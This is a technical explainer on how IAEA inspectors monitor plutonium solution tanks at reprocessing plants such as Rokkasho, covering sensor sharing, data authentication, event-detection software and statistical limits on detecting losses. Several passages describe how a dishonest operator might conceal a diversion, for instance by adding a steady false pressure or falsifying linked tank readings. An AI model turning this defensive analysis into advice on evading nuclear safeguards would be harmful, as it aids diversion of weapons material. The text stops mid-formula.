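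*Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), by staff of JNFL and the American company Orano Federal Services, reports that JNFL looked for ways to reduce the cost of installing and maintaining safeguards systems. JNFL chose signal splitting, in which one of the operator's sensors sends its signal to both the operator and the inspectors.

The Solution Measurement and Monitoring System (SMMS) has two parts. SMMS-1 uses the inspectors' own gauges on the most important vessels, and SMMS-2 uses the operator's sensors.

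| | SMMS-1 | SMMS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 12 | 80 |
| Sensors | High-accuracy pressure gauges | Mainly industrial pressure gauges, with some temperature sensors and neutron detectors |
| Owner of the sensors | IAEA | Operator |
| Start of the inspectors' equipment | At the operator's dip-tube lines | After the operator's sensor |
| Users | IAEA and Japanese state inspectors | IAEA, Japanese state inspectors and the operator |

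SMMS-1 also measures the absolute pressure above the liquid in the plutonium evaporator. The neutron detectors in SMMS-2 are on the extractors, where acid and solvent flow past each other continuously. A level reading would reveal little about how much plutonium an extractor holds, but the neutron count gives some indication.

### From the gauge to the inspectors' computer

Suppose the 8 m³ example tank is one of the 12 SMMS-1 vessels, and its level pressure is 25,497 Pa. Air in the operator's pipes carries the pressure out of the cell to the inspectors' gauge. A programmable controller, a small industrial computer, reads the gauge and passes the value to a PC. The PC checks that the equipment is working properly, stores the reading temporarily and sends it, protected against alteration, to the inspectors' central computer. Software on that computer converts the pressures into density and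 volume and looks for signs of transfers.

In an SMMS-2 tank, the operator's sensor turns the pressure into an electrical signal. One branch of the signal goes to the operator and the other to an inspectors' cabinet in the same building, which passes the data to the central computer. If Rokkasho recorded each vessel every 30 seconds, as Tokai does, its 92 vessels would produce about 265,000 sets of readings a day, so inspectors need software to review them.

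The PC buffers data, storing it briefly so that a broken connection does not leave a gap in the record like the one that hid a 67-litre transfer at Idaho. Gaps matter more to an inspector than to a plant engineer, because a dishonest operator could move liquid during a power cut and blame the gap on the power supply.

The Tokai system is designed to prevent gaps. If the power fails, batteries take over until the emergency generator starts, within 20 seconds. If the generator fails too, the computers shut down in an orderly way before the batteries run out, and restart by themselves when the power returns. The main computer keeps its data on two hard disks in case one fails. It also exchanges signals with the controller at regular intervals, so that each can detect a failure in the other. Once a day, the system checks the zero of every high-accuracy gauge and records an alarm if it has moved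 too far. Other alarms warn of an overheated solution, a failure of the stirring air or a pressure so high that a dip tube has probably plugged.

The instruments at Rokkasho have aged while the plant has waited to open. *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, October 2014) reports that the Agency upgraded the SMMS-1 data-collection hardware and the operating software in its local cabinets. The upgrade added several levels of redundancy, so spare components can take over when others fail.

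The new software also lets inspectors calibrate a gauge in place with portable equipment. Taking the gauge to a workshop would break continuity of knowledge, and inspectors would have to verify the gauge and its connections again when it came back.

The central computer receives more than tank readings. The Agency built an inspector information system for Rokkasho to combine the data from its instruments, the operator's declarations and the laboratory results. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from this experience that such a system should protect all data in transmission, flag discrepancies automatically and have no physical connection to the systems that run the plant, so that it cannot interfere with them. The Agency began work on its system much too late, and changes to the format of declarations and the way data were sent were costly.

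### What authentication has to cover

Authentication means making sure that a reading comes from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered it. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) extends the term to everything inspectors do to satisfy themselves that a system's data reflect real conditions in the plant. Before the Agency approves equipment, its experts or outside specialists look for ways to defeat it, assuming that the adversary is the operator, helped by the state. This is a demanding assumption, because the operator runs the building and its power supply, and the state may employ very capable engineers.

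**Enclosures.** Inspectors put gauges, raw-data cables and the computers that handle unprotected data inside tamper-indicating enclosures, which are boxes or pipes that show visible damage if anyone opens or drills into them. An ordinary locked cabinet is acceptable only if the Agency has certified it or taken equivalent measures. Inspectors have to examine the enclosures in person, which requires an escort from the plant's staff and sometimes scaffolding.

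At Tokai, state and Agency inspectors sealed the cabinet doors, and opening a door sets off an alarm that the system records. Plates close the cabinets from below. Changing the data or reading the program code requires a password made of two parts, one held by the state and the other by the Agency, so neither can do it alone.

Tokai uses optical fibre between cabinets because it is hard to cut and rejoin, and the system checks the fibre for breaks. Workers took several days to lay the cables, and nobody could watch the cables at night. The installers therefore shone a steady light into one end of each laid cable and continuously measured its brightness at the other end, with a sensor and a recorder under the Agency's seal. The brightness did not change, which showed that nobody had interfered with the cables. The operator left the fibre until last so that the system could start monitoring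 itself as soon as an inspector had looked over the cables.

Inspectors can also test a fibre later with an instrument that sends pulses of light along it and times the reflections. A new splice would probably show up as an extra reflection or a loss of light.

**Signed data.** A computer inside an enclosure can add a digital signature to each record before sending it out. It calculates the signature from the record and a secret key. Inspectors check the signature with a matching key, which cannot create signatures. If someone changes 25,497 Pa to 25,400 Pa on the way, the signature no longer matches, so a signed record can safely travel over an unguarded cable. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation where signed data travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers. They advise signing as close to the sensor as possible, because the cable before that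 point needs physical protection.

A signature cannot show that a reading was correct when the computer signed it. If someone feeds a false pressure into the pipe leading to a gauge, the system will sign and deliver the false reading as usual. Hiding the removal of 100 litres from the example tank would require adding only about 320 Pa to the level pressure, equivalent to a few centimetres of water, but the added pressure would have to be steady and leave a believable density.

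**Portable pressure checks.** All the high-accuracy gauges at Tokai have test ports, where inspectors connect their own reference gauge so that both gauges receive the same pressure. The inspectors then compare their reading with the value in the main computer. If the two agree, the installed gauge is accurate and the value has reached the computer unchanged. The check cannot detect a false pressure introduced closer to the tank, because it would reach both gauges.

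Inspectors can order samples at short notice and compare the density measured in the laboratory with the density from the dip tubes, which would help expose a false pressure reading. The sampling system at Rokkasho belongs to the operator, so the Agency had to add equipment to track its sample bottles and make sure the samples came from the right vessel.

Liquid that leaves one tank should arrive in the next, so comparing the readings of adjoining tanks can reveal a diversion. Suppose an operator ships 1,100 litres from one tank, diverts 100 litres on the way and lets 1,000 litres reach the second. The operator could hide the loss by raising the second tank's reading by the equivalent of 100 litres. But when that tank was emptied, the record would show either 100 litres left at the bottom or a shipment 100 litres larger than the third tank received. The operator would therefore have to keep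 falsifying readings long after the theft. Measurement error would hide some of these discrepancies, so the comparison works better against one large theft than against many small ones.

**Delayed access.** Under the Agency's policy on shared equipment, neither the operator nor the state should normally see the inspectors' data before the operator has submitted a declaration. Otherwise, the operator could adjust the declaration to match the inspectors' measurements. The delay may be awkward for an honest operator, who could use the data to prepare the declaration. Tolk and colleagues say that where the delay would cause serious problems, the equipment may not be suitable for sharing.

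In the Tokai system that Satoh and colleagues describe, by contrast, the main computer continuously sent the latest readings to the operator's own computer, which displayed them as graphs. The operator could see what the inspectors would see, but could not use this connection to alter the stored data.

### Why the operator's sensors deserve less trust

Protection of an SMMS-1 reading covers the gauge and everything after it, but protection of an SMMS-2 reading may begin only where the operator's signal splits. Ehinger and Johnson describe the SMMS-1 gauges as independent and authenticated, but do not say this of the SMMS-2 sensors.

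Even an honest operator has to repair and adjust sensors like these, which it uses every day, and when a technician resets a gauge, the inspectors' record also shifts. The Agency's usual rule for shared equipment is to seal it, forbid the operator to touch it without an inspector present, and have Agency staff maintain the critical parts. Applying this rule to 80 vessels would be hard on a plant that runs day and night, because an operator who cannot quickly repair a gauge may have to stop the process that depends on it.

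Delayed access is also of little use in SMMS-2, because the operator already receives the signal from the same sensor. The IAEA warns in slides on shared equipment that safeguards may be easier to defeat when the operator or the state can see the data directly or knows exactly how well the equipment performs. For example, an operator who knows a gauge's normal scatter can plan to remove amounts too small to stand out from it.

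Comparing tanks helps less when the operator controls the sensors on both. At Karlsruhe, a forger would have had to keep several pen recorders consistent by hand. Someone able to interfere with the sensors in a modern plant could probably use a computer to alter several signals consistently at once. This is harder when solution from an SMMS-2 tank goes into one of the 12 SMMS-1 vessels, which have the Agency's gauges, because the forger then has to match a much better protected reading.

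SMMS-2 is therefore weak evidence that a dishonest operator has diverted nothing. It is still useful for routine work, such as spotting an undeclared transfer that the operator has not tried to hide or investigating an odd balance.

### The cost of adding protection later

Before construction began at Rokkasho in 1993, Sonnier, Mangan and colleagues (1989) had already asked, in *Authentication of Operator-Designed Monitoring Systems*, how inspectors could authenticate information from systems that operators had designed. They noted that the Agency had recently been offered such systems, and they expected more offers. Even so, most of the safeguards systems at Rokkasho were originally designed with little or no authentication. Ehinger and Johnson write that adding it afterwards significantly increased the systems' total cost, though they do not give a figure. They believe that early consultation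 and proper vulnerability tests would have avoided the expense.

Tolk and colleagues describe how such costs arose at a facility they do not name. The designers had run long cables from the sensors to the electronics that digitised the signals, and nobody had enclosed the cables in protective pipe during construction. Workers later had to install several hundred metres of it. They could pull a cable through only a limited length of pipe at a time, so they also had to add sealed junction boxes. Inspectors then had to keep checking the pipe and the seals. Much of this work would have been unnecessary if the electronics had been closer to the sensors.

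The planners at Rokkasho had intended inspectors to share the operator's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Inspectors now check randomly chosen drums with their own equipment.

Because of these difficulties, Ehinger and Johnson strongly recommended in 2009 that the operator, the state and the Agency each have independent instruments wherever possible. They thought it might have been cheaper and more practical for the Agency to own the monitoring equipment at Rokkasho from the start. In *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, Johnson and Ehinger (2010) were more cautious, saying only that independently owned systems "may be a better choice when possible". They added that the Agency cannot afford to equip a large commercial plant alone and has to share the cost with the state and the operator.

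JNFL's preference for signal splitting is therefore understandable, because it saves the operator from installing and maintaining a second set of instruments. Much of the extra expense comes from making the shared signal trustworthy to another party. The cheaper option overall probably depends on how early the designers plan for authentication, and at Rokkasho they planned for it late.

Independent gauges still depend partly on the operator. Even SMMS-1 receives its pressures through the operator's dip tubes, and another set would be hard to install in a tank inside a closed, radioactive cell. Ehinger and Johnson accept that lack of space will always force the parties to share some systems.

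## How tank records are turned into a history of transfers

The instruments at Rokkasho supply pressures and temperatures, but inspectors need a record of transfers, with entries such as "2,000 litres left tank A at 10:07 and reached tank B by 10:30". According to Ehinger and Johnson, inspectors at Tokai at first worked mainly from simple graphs and their own experience, and the software for evaluating the data lagged behind the instruments. Inspectors at Rokkasho use a program called the Solution Monitoring Software.

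Such programs filter the raw readings, mark the start and end of each event, and label the event. They then try to match each receipt in one tank with a shipment from another, compare the result with the operator's declaration, and alert an inspector to any discrepancy.

A history like this can help show where and when a loss occurred, which a plutonium balance cannot do. *Monitoring of Nuclear Material Movements at a Reprocessing Plant* (Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and Dzbikowicz) reports that each of two production lines at La Hague, the large French plant, processed about 800 kg of plutonium a month. A discrepancy in the monthly figures did not show where or when it arose.

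### Two transfers between two tanks

Suppose tank A holds 8,000 litres of solution and sends 2,000 litres to tank B, which already holds 1,000 litres. The density in both tanks stays at 1,300 kg/m³. The liquid moves at 100 litres a minute from 10:07 to 10:27, and the computer stores a reading every five minutes. The next day the operator repeats the transfer, but someone draws off 5% of the flow, or 100 litres, from the pipe between the tanks. The table gives the volumes in litres.

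| Time | A, normal day | B, normal day | A, day of the loss | B, day of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8,001 | 1,000 |
| 10:05 | 8,001 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,001 |
| 10:10 | 7,700 | 1,279 | 7,700 | 1,265 |
| 10:15 | 7,201 | 1,780 | 7,200 | 1,741 |
| 10:20 | 6,700 | 2,281 | 6,701 | 2,216 |
| 10:25 | 6,199 | 2,780 | 6,200 | 2,690 |
| 10:30 | 6,000 | 2,994 | 6,000 | 2,893 |
| 10:35 | 6,001 | 2,995 | 6,000 | 2,892 |

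On the normal day, A drops by 2,001 litres between 10:05 and 10:30 and B gains 1,994. The transfer difference, the amount one tank appears to ship minus the amount the next appears to receive, is 7 litres, or 9 kg. Some of the liquid stayed in the pipe, and the rest of the difference is scatter in the readings. On the second day, A drops by 2,000 litres and B gains 1,892, a transfer difference of 108 litres, or 140 kg. Tank A's record looks the same on both days, so an inspector who watched only that tank would not notice the larger difference.

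### Filtering the readings

The system at Tokai records data from every vessel every 30 seconds, which is more than an inspector needs for most purposes. Evaluation software typically reduces the data to one set of values for level, density, temperature, volume and mass every few minutes.

The filter has to remove spikes without creating false changes. If nine of ten records give 8,000 litres and a fault makes the tenth read 8,400, the mean is 8,040, as though 40 litres had arrived. The median, or middle value, is still 8,000. Another way to save space is to store a new point only when the signal leaves a set band around its previous course. The commercial databases that Janssens-Maenhout and colleagues used can do this. Changes that stay inside the band are not stored, so the width of the band limits what inspectors can detect.

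Averaging also blurs the moments when a transfer starts or stops. In the example, A holds 8,000 litres until 10:07 and 7,700 litres at 10:10. The average from 10:05 to 10:10 would be about 7,910 litres, which matches neither the volume before the transfer nor the volume at 10:10. *Signal Estimation Using Wavelet Analysis of Solution Monitoring Data for Nuclear Safeguards* compares seven ways of smoothing tank data. All seven made larger errors near the points of change than elsewhere, by a factor of about 2.4 to nearly 30. The readings near those points matter most for working out how much liquid moved.

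### Marking where an event begins and ends

The simplest way to mark events is to subtract each reading from the next and flag any difference above a threshold, ignoring its sign. If the readings scatter by about 1 litre, the difference between two of them scatters by about 1.4 litres (1 × √2), so scatter alone would rarely exceed a threshold of 10 litres. On the normal day, A's differences are +1, −301, −499, −501, −501, −199 and +1. The program flags the five large differences and joins them into one event because they are consecutive and all negative. The event starts at 10:05, the last reading before the volume began to fall, and ends at 10:30, the first reading after it stopped falling.

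This rule catches fast transfers but misses slow ones. A leak of 1 litre a minute changes the volume by only 5 litres between readings, so it never crosses the threshold, yet it would remove 1,440 litres in a day. Lowering the threshold to 3 litres would catch the leak, but scatter would then cause false marks many times a day.

The event marker that Burr and colleagues wrote at Los Alamos in the 1990s begins similarly, with a module called Events Finder that searches the record for significant changes in level and marks roughly where each one starts and stops. Two more modules then use rules based on the tanks' past behaviour to identify what kind of event each one was and match it with the corresponding event.

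Later methods improve the marking. One approach compares the average of a block of readings with the average of the next block, and repeats this for blocks of different lengths. This is the idea behind the Haar wavelet, a mathematical tool for finding changes at several scales. For the earlier leak of 1 litre a minute, with blocks of eight readings (40 minutes), the averages of neighbouring blocks differ by 40 litres, while random scatter in that difference is only about 0.5 litres. This makes the leak easy to see, though the time it began is less clear.

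A second step therefore finds when the change happened. The program fits one straight line to the readings before the change and another to those after it, and takes the point where the lines cross. In the example, A stays at 8,000 litres and then falls by about 100 litres a minute, reaching 7,700 at 10:10 and 7,201 at 10:15. The lines cross at 10:07, when the transfer really began, although the computer stored no reading then. *Inverse Modelling Requirements for a Nuclear Materials Safeguards Tool* (Miller, 2001), a Glasgow doctoral thesis, includes this method among the ways to locate a change.

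Fitting lines to a record requires knowing how many changes to look for, because too few lines average out a real change and too many split one shipment into several. Programs therefore first isolate a stretch of record that should contain a single start or stop.

European inspectors use Data Analysis and Interpretation (DAI), a program written at the Ispra research centre. DAI slides a time window along the record and calculates the average slope around each point (Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and Dzbikowicz, 2006, *Advanced Solution Monitoring*). When the slope enters the range the user has set for filling, the program marks the start of filling.

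Users reported that the method of moving liquid affects how transfers are marked. Reprocessing plants often use air or a siphon instead of mechanical pumps, because contaminated pumps are hard to repair. A siphon transfer begins differently from a pumped one, and the level does not fall in a straight line. The Ispra team added a separate description of siphon emptying that includes the tube's diameter, length and friction and the height difference between the tanks. DAI then correctly marked the start of siphon transfers in data from a Japanese demonstration facility.

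### How marking errors imitate losses

Suppose the program marks the start of A's normal shipment one reading late, at 10:10. The shipment now appears to be 1,700 litres (7,700 − 6,000), but B has still gained 1,994, so the transfer shows a false gain of 294 litres. The other 300 litres of A's shipment appear as a loss during the wait before it, when A should have been idle. Because the false gain and false loss nearly cancel, an inspector who sees both can usually guess the cause, but one who sees only the loss may start an investigation.

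Infrequent readings can miss the peak when a tank starts to empty as soon as it is full. If B began shipping 50 litres a minute at 10:27, the highest reading in the record would be 2,844 litres at 10:30, 150 litres below the true peak. The program would underestimate both B's receipt and its next shipment by 150 litres, so liquid would seem to be lost on the way into B and gained on the way out. Readings every minute would reduce the error to 50 litres at most. Fitting lines to the readings from filling and emptying can recover the peak if each phase includes several readings.

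Some tanks never settle because they constantly feed a process such as an extraction column. Suppose B sends 20 litres a minute onwards while it receives from A. Between 10:05 and 10:30 it ships 500 litres, so its volume rises by only 1,494 litres. To find how much B received, the program has to add back the 500 litres, which it can only estimate from the rate at which B was emptying before and after the transfer. An estimate 5% too low would make 25 litres seem to disappear. Burr and colleagues found transfers into such a tank harder to check for this reason. Better gauges would help only partly, because the outflow itself may change during the transfer.

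### Labelling events and finding their partners

After marking an event, the program works out what it was. The table shows typical patterns, though they vary with the equipment.

| Event | Volume | Density | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Rises steadily | May shift towards that of the incoming solution | A matching shipment in another tank |
| Shipment | Falls steadily | Steady until the upper tube is uncovered | A matching receipt in another tank |
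| Wait | Nearly constant, with slow evaporation | Nearly constant, with a slow rise | No change that evaporation cannot explain |
| Mixing with air | Noisy, with a small shift up or down | Noisy, with a small shift the opposite way | The same mass before and after |
| Sampling | Drops a little, then recovers within minutes | Steady | A return almost to the original volume |
| Recirculation | Drops as solution fills the pump and pipes | Evens out if the tank was layered | A return when the pump stops |

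Recirculation means pumping solution out of a tank and back into it, usually to mix it. Its first few minutes look like the start of a shipment, so a program that labels events too early will mislabel some.

At Los Alamos, a module called Events Classifier compared the tank level during each event with a small library of known shapes. If past transfers from one tank to another had always involved about the same volume, its rules could also include the normal range of volumes. The first version recognised shipments, receipts and the two halves of a sampling event, and labelled everything else "unknown". Burr and colleagues planned to add mixing, evaporation and chemical adjustments as they learned more about how the tanks behaved.

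The third module, Events Reconciler, looked for the partner of each event. A sampling drop should have a recovery in the same tank, and a shipment should have a receipt in another tank at about the same time. The module compared the two volumes or masses and marked the match as true, possible or false. A possible match had the right timing but agreed only within a wider tolerance. With a limit of 20 litres for a true match and 60 for a possible one, the normal transfer in the example would be a true match and the one with the loss would be a false one. The program flagged events without a partner for an inspector.

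The program also kept running totals of the differences, which could reveal an error in a tank's calibration or liquid building up in a pipe. To test it, Burr's team used interactive graphs to mark and label the events in simulated data by hand, then compared their results with the program's. Simulated data are easier to interpret than data from real tanks, so this tested the program's logic more than its performance in a plant.

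Inspectors then compare the tank record with the operator's declaration. If the operator has declared a transfer of 2,000 litres from A to B that morning, they can check the route, the time and the amount. They also look for events that appear in only one of the two sources. On the day of the loss, the declaration would match A's record but not B's. Ehinger and Johnson want declarations to include schedules and relevant operating information as well as quantities. They also want the inspectors' system to flag changes to the schedule and the completion of planned actions.

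### Two ways to judge an event

Inspectors can compare a tank's behaviour with its own normal behaviour, or with the behaviour of the tanks connected to it.

A tank's reference signature is the normal shape of its cycle. DAI represents it as a sequence of blocks, such as fill, hold, stir, hold and empty, each with limits on its slope and duration. The program checks that the blocks occur in the right order and reports any that are missing, repeated or incomplete. The developers call this comparison of a tank's record with its expected pattern auto-correlation, but it is not the statistical measure of the same name.

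The European team also applied the method to neutron and gamma-ray detectors that monitor spent fuel before shearing. Each assembly normally goes into a measuring pit, comes out, tilts and enters the shear, and the detectors record a typical series of peaks and flat stretches. In real records, the team found that some assemblies were measured twice and others went back without entering the shear. Neither was evidence of diversion, but an inspector would want to know about both.

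The program compares one tank with another using the transfer difference. It also checks how much each tank's volume and mass change during every wait, so that the record has no gaps. Stealing solution from tank A during a wait would affect the changes measured for that wait, and stealing it from the pipe would affect the transfer difference. JAEA, working with Los Alamos, added a hypothetical removal to real tank records and then tried to measure it. It reports that analysing level and density together, with an allowance for evaporation, determined the amount accurately, though its summary gives no figures.

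DAI uses status codes to find pairs of events. When a tank is due to send or receive, its signal changes from "passive" to "ready". A significant change in level then makes it "active", sometimes after further checks. The program compares the masses in connected tanks that are active at the same time, a step called cross-correlation.

Each comparison can miss something. On the day of the loss, A's cycle matches its signature exactly, and B fills at about 95 litres a minute instead of 100. If B's signature allows the slope to vary by 10%, it will not reveal the theft, but the transfer difference will. If an operator runs an undeclared batch through the plant and loses none of it, every transfer balances, so the transfer differences will not reveal the batch. The signature might reveal it if the operator rushed the batch or handled it unusually. Otherwise, inspectors would have to notice that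 the tanks had completed one more cycle than the operator had declared.

The Solution Monitoring Software at Rokkasho uses both methods. According to Ehinger and Johnson, it automatically analyses the pressure, temperature and neutron data, detects events, compares them with reference signatures, and raises an alarm if they differ. It also calculates the volume that moves at each transfer point and compares the sending vessel with the receiving one. Inspectors use it routinely in their office at the plant, where they can adjust its settings and view the records. For the missing 100 litres in the example, a program like this should raise an alarm for the pair A and B, and an inspector could then compare the two records side by side.

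When DAI finds a deviation, it raises an alarm, stops analysing that cycle and resumes at a fixed point in the next one. This keeps one odd event from confusing the later analysis, but the rest of the interrupted cycle gets no automatic check. An inspector who dismisses the alarm as a gauge fault without reading the rest of that cycle's record could miss a real loss an hour later.

### Ruling out the innocent explanations

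An alarm means the record does not match the program's prediction, and theft is only one possible reason. DAI lists the possible errors in procedure, and the inspector decides the actual cause. The table shows how an inspector might test the ordinary explanations for the missing 108 litres. It assumes that B has a floor area of 4 m² and that the solution expands by 0.07% per degree.

| Explanation | How to test it | Result in the example |
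|---|---|---|
| Solution stayed in the pipe | Find the pipe's capacity, and see whether the next receipt is too large | A 30 m pipe with a 25 mm bore holds only about 15 litres |
| The program marked the event wrongly | Compare readings from the waits on either side | From 10:00 to 10:35, 109 litres are still missing |
| The solution cooled and shrank | Compare masses, and check the temperature | The batch would have had to cool by about 77 °C, and the mass would not have changed |
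| Water evaporated | Look for a rise in density | B's density would be about 1,310 kg/m³, and it is still 1,300 |
| B's gauge drifted | Test it with a portable reference gauge | It would have had to drift by about 340 Pa in half an hour |
| B's calibration is wrong | Look at earlier transfers over the same range of levels | The difference the day before was only 7 litres |
| Some solution went to another tank | Check every tank with a pipe to the line | A rise of about 100 litres elsewhere would explain it |

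Instrument faults such as plugged tubes have their own patterns, which an inspector would also look for in the density and the signal noise.

Some of these tests need only the stored data, and an inspector can do them within minutes. Others depend on what inspectors learned when they checked the plant's design. For example, inspectors can't rule out a second route for the liquid unless they know all the pipes connected to the line. If none of the explanations works, the inspector can ask the operator, request a sample from B or visit the area. The data show that liquid is missing from the monitored tanks, but inspectors need other evidence to establish where it went.

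### Searching a simulation for the cause

An inspector at a large plant may have to consider many such explanations at once, and several may be true together. Model-based diagnosis automates part of this reasoning. A computer simulates the plant to calculate where the plutonium should be, then compares the result with the tank readings. If they disagree, the program tries possible causes in the simulation, such as a leak, an unrecorded transfer or a faulty gauge, to find the one that reproduces the readings.

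Miller designed a system of this kind as part of British support for the IAEA. It was meant to give assurance over hours and days, with other methods covering longer periods. The simulation requires the flow between vessels, but operators discourage flow meters inside the process because they are expensive to maintain and may weaken the containment. The program therefore calculates flows from changes in tank volume, and takes concentrations from laboratory samples.

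For disagreements that arise quickly, a set of detectors lists possible causes, and the program chooses the most likely. The user sets the probabilities by judgement, treating some events as more acceptable than others. In the example, the program might choose a 5% error in B's gauge over an unrecorded loss from the pipe because gauge errors are more common. That is a sensible first guess, but if the user always rates theft as very unlikely, the program will choose an innocent cause whenever one fits, which could help a thief.

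Over longer periods, small errors accumulate and the simulated plant drifts from the real one, so the model puts some of the plutonium in the wrong tanks. Miller's program first checks for a large proportional error in a tank's readings. If it finds none, it calculates how much material it would have to move between the simulated tanks to match the real ones. A large adjustment suggests that something may have happened in the plant.

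The main difficulty is that different causes can produce the same readings. A theft of 5% of the flow and a gauge that registers only 95% of each change in B explain the example transfer equally well. More data can distinguish them. Suppose B later ships the batch to a third tank, C. If B's gauge is wrong, C will appear to gain about 100 litres more than B appears to lose. If someone took the solution, the two amounts will match. Until then, the program can only list both explanations.

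Noise is another problem, because calculating a flow from volumes magnifies small errors. If two readings a minute apart each have an error of about 1 litre, the calculated flow is uncertain by about 1.4 litres a minute, which is 70% of a slow feed of 2 litres a minute. Using readings half an hour apart reduces the uncertainty to about 0.05 litres a minute, but hides anything that happens in between.

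Miller tested the system on data from a hypothetical plant and thought it unlikely to be used in its existing form, because it had not been tested enough on real data. Some of its component algorithms had already worked on real plant records. Records that contain a known theft are much harder to obtain. Burr, DeMuth and colleagues had hoped to use data from Barnwell, an American plant that closed in 1983, because they included deliberate removals of material, but problems with the data made them less useful than expected (*Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards*, 2012).

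## How large a loss the tank data can reveal

Barnwell's records of known removals survive only as printed graphs. According to a status report by Burr and colleagues, staff digitised one of five test runs, each about a week long, by placing points by hand along curves that often crossed. They then had trouble finding the removals on the time axis, and shipments from one tank did not match receipts in the next. Ehinger, who had taken part in the original tests, could not explain the inconsistencies.

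Researchers therefore use simulations to estimate the chance of detecting a loss, and their first simulations overestimated it. The status report cites a study, due to appear in the Journal of Nuclear Science and Technology in 2012, in which Tom Burr, Mitsutoshi Suzuki, John Howell and Michael Hamada made simulated tank data more like a real plant's.

### Making simulated tanks realistic

The team started with a University of Glasgow program that simulates uranium, plutonium, nitric acid and water moving between tanks in five-minute steps. Without changes, the program makes every cycle of a tank identical. The team used four tanks: an input accountability tank, two buffer tanks and a control tank. The buffer tanks hold solution between stages of the process, and the control tank feeds the next stage continuously. The team converted the output to one-minute readings and added the following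 effects.

| Effect | How the team modelled it |
|---|---|
| Gauge and calibration errors | Random and systematic errors in volume and density |
| Scatter in transfers that gauge errors cannot explain | Random, with a standard deviation of 2% of the amount shipped |
| Liquid left in pipes and pumps, or picked up from them | One of three amounts, typically about 1% of the shipment, added or subtracted at random |
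| Evaporation and condensation | Changes in the contents during waits |
| Marking errors | Software marked the starts and stops of events in the simulated data, with its own mistakes |
| Uneven outflow from the control tank | The flow rate varied by 1% from one shipment to the next |

The team then simulated 1,000 batches with nothing stolen and measured the scatter in the results. Between the input tank and the first buffer tank, which both work in batches, the transfer difference had a standard deviation of about 7% of the amount shipped. Between the second buffer tank and the control tank it was 11%, because the control tank was shipping while it received. Real plant data had shown about 10%, so the simulation was in the right range. A rough calculation that left out marking errors gave only about 3%.

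These figures are five to ten times larger than expected from calibration tests and the international accuracy targets. The missing 108 litres in the earlier example of tanks A and B stood out because the normal difference was only 7 litres. If the differences for 2,000-litre transfers normally had a standard deviation of 7%, or 140 litres, an inspector would have no reason to investigate a difference of 108 litres.

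Measurements during waits scattered much less, by about 2% of the tank's volume. Calibration errors nearly cancel during a wait, no pipe is involved, and marking the start or end a few minutes early or late makes little difference. Even 2% seems high for a carefully run tank, since Hosoma's random error at Tokai was 0.13% and evaporation there took about 0.03% of a full tank each day. The team judged 2% reasonable compared with the real records it had, but the scatter for a quiet storage tank could probably be smaller.

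### Errors that do not follow the bell curve

Inspectors usually set an alarm limit at some multiple of the standard deviation of the errors, which they assume are normally distributed. Liquid left in pipes can make that assumption wrong. Suppose the difference between the volumes sent and received scatters around zero for most transfers, with a standard deviation of 10 litres, but one transfer in twenty leaves 50 litres in the pipe and another one in twenty picks up 50 litres left there before. The overall standard deviation is 18.7 litres, so a limit of three standard deviations is 56 litres. If the errors were normally distributed, 0.27% of transfers with no diversion would exceed that limit. In this example 2.7% do, so there are ten times as many false alarms.

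The normal distribution can also overestimate how many honest transfers fall beyond two standard deviations. If a quarter of transfers leave 30 litres behind and another quarter pick up 30 litres, the share is 2.3% instead of the predicted 4.6%.

In the simulation, a limit meant to give false alarms 1% of the time gave them only 0.1% of the time for transfers from the input tank, but 3% of the time for waits in the same tank. For those waits, a limit meant to give false alarms 0.1% of the time gave them 0.4% of the time. The team found no general rule for predicting whether a tank would give more or fewer false alarms than intended, and advised inspectors to set limits separately for each tank and each pair of tanks.

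Calculating reliable alarm probabilities takes a long record of past events. Probabilities calculated from only 30 events were unreliable, while 100 events gave nearly the same answer as 1,000. If each batch at Rokkasho contained 20 kg of plutonium, the 0.6 t planned for fiscal year 2027 and the roughly 1.4 t for 2028 would make up 100 batches. Inspectors could spend the first two years of operation learning what is normal, and the plant may behave differently during startup than it does later.

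### What the Savannah River tanks looked like

The team also examined records from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. Burr and colleagues describe the data as hourly level and density readings, without temperature, from nine uranium storage tanks between May 2005 and April 2007. The tanks resemble the simulated ones. According to JAEA's *Continuous Monitoring of Nuclear Material*, two of them take turns filling a third, batches then pass through two more, and the last one ships solution continuously.

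During 2005 one tank's volume hardly changed in its first ten or so waits, then began to behave differently. Its rates of change formed one large cluster and one smaller one, as if they came from two different conditions. For two tanks, with 129 and 208 recorded waits, the team calculated the chance of an alarm for a range of added losses, first using a normal distribution and then using one drawn from the tank's own record. The normal distribution gave the higher chance for both tanks, so an inspector who relied on it would have been overconfident about detecting a loss.

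These records contain no known theft. They can show how much honest tanks vary, but the losses in the calculation were hypothetical.

### Adding up small losses

A small loss on every transfer may never cross a limit that applies to one transfer at a time. Quality engineers have a standard tool for this problem, the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of the differences and raises an alarm when the total gets too high:

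new total = old total + latest difference − allowance, or zero if that is negative

The differences are in standard deviations, and a loss counts as positive. The allowance is small, often half the loss that the inspector wants to catch, and it stops ordinary scatter from building up. Suppose the allowance is 0.25 and six transfers in a row give differences of 0.4, −0.6, 1.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 1.3. The total after each transfer is then 0.15, 0, 0.85, 1.40, 1.35 and 2.40. None of the six differences is remarkable, but the total has risen from 0 to 2.40 since the second transfer. Without the reset at zero, a long run of apparent gains would push the total far below zero, and a later theft would go unnoticed until it had brought the total back up.

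Tank data give two numbers for each event, the difference in mass and the difference in volume. The team used a version of the test by the statistician Ronald Crosier that follows both at once. It keeps a running pair of totals, measures how far the pair is from zero, and shrinks it towards zero by the allowance each time. Mass and volume usually err together, because the same pressure readings produce both, so the distance has to take account of their correlation, r:

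distance² = (m² − 2rmv + v²) ÷ (1 − r²)

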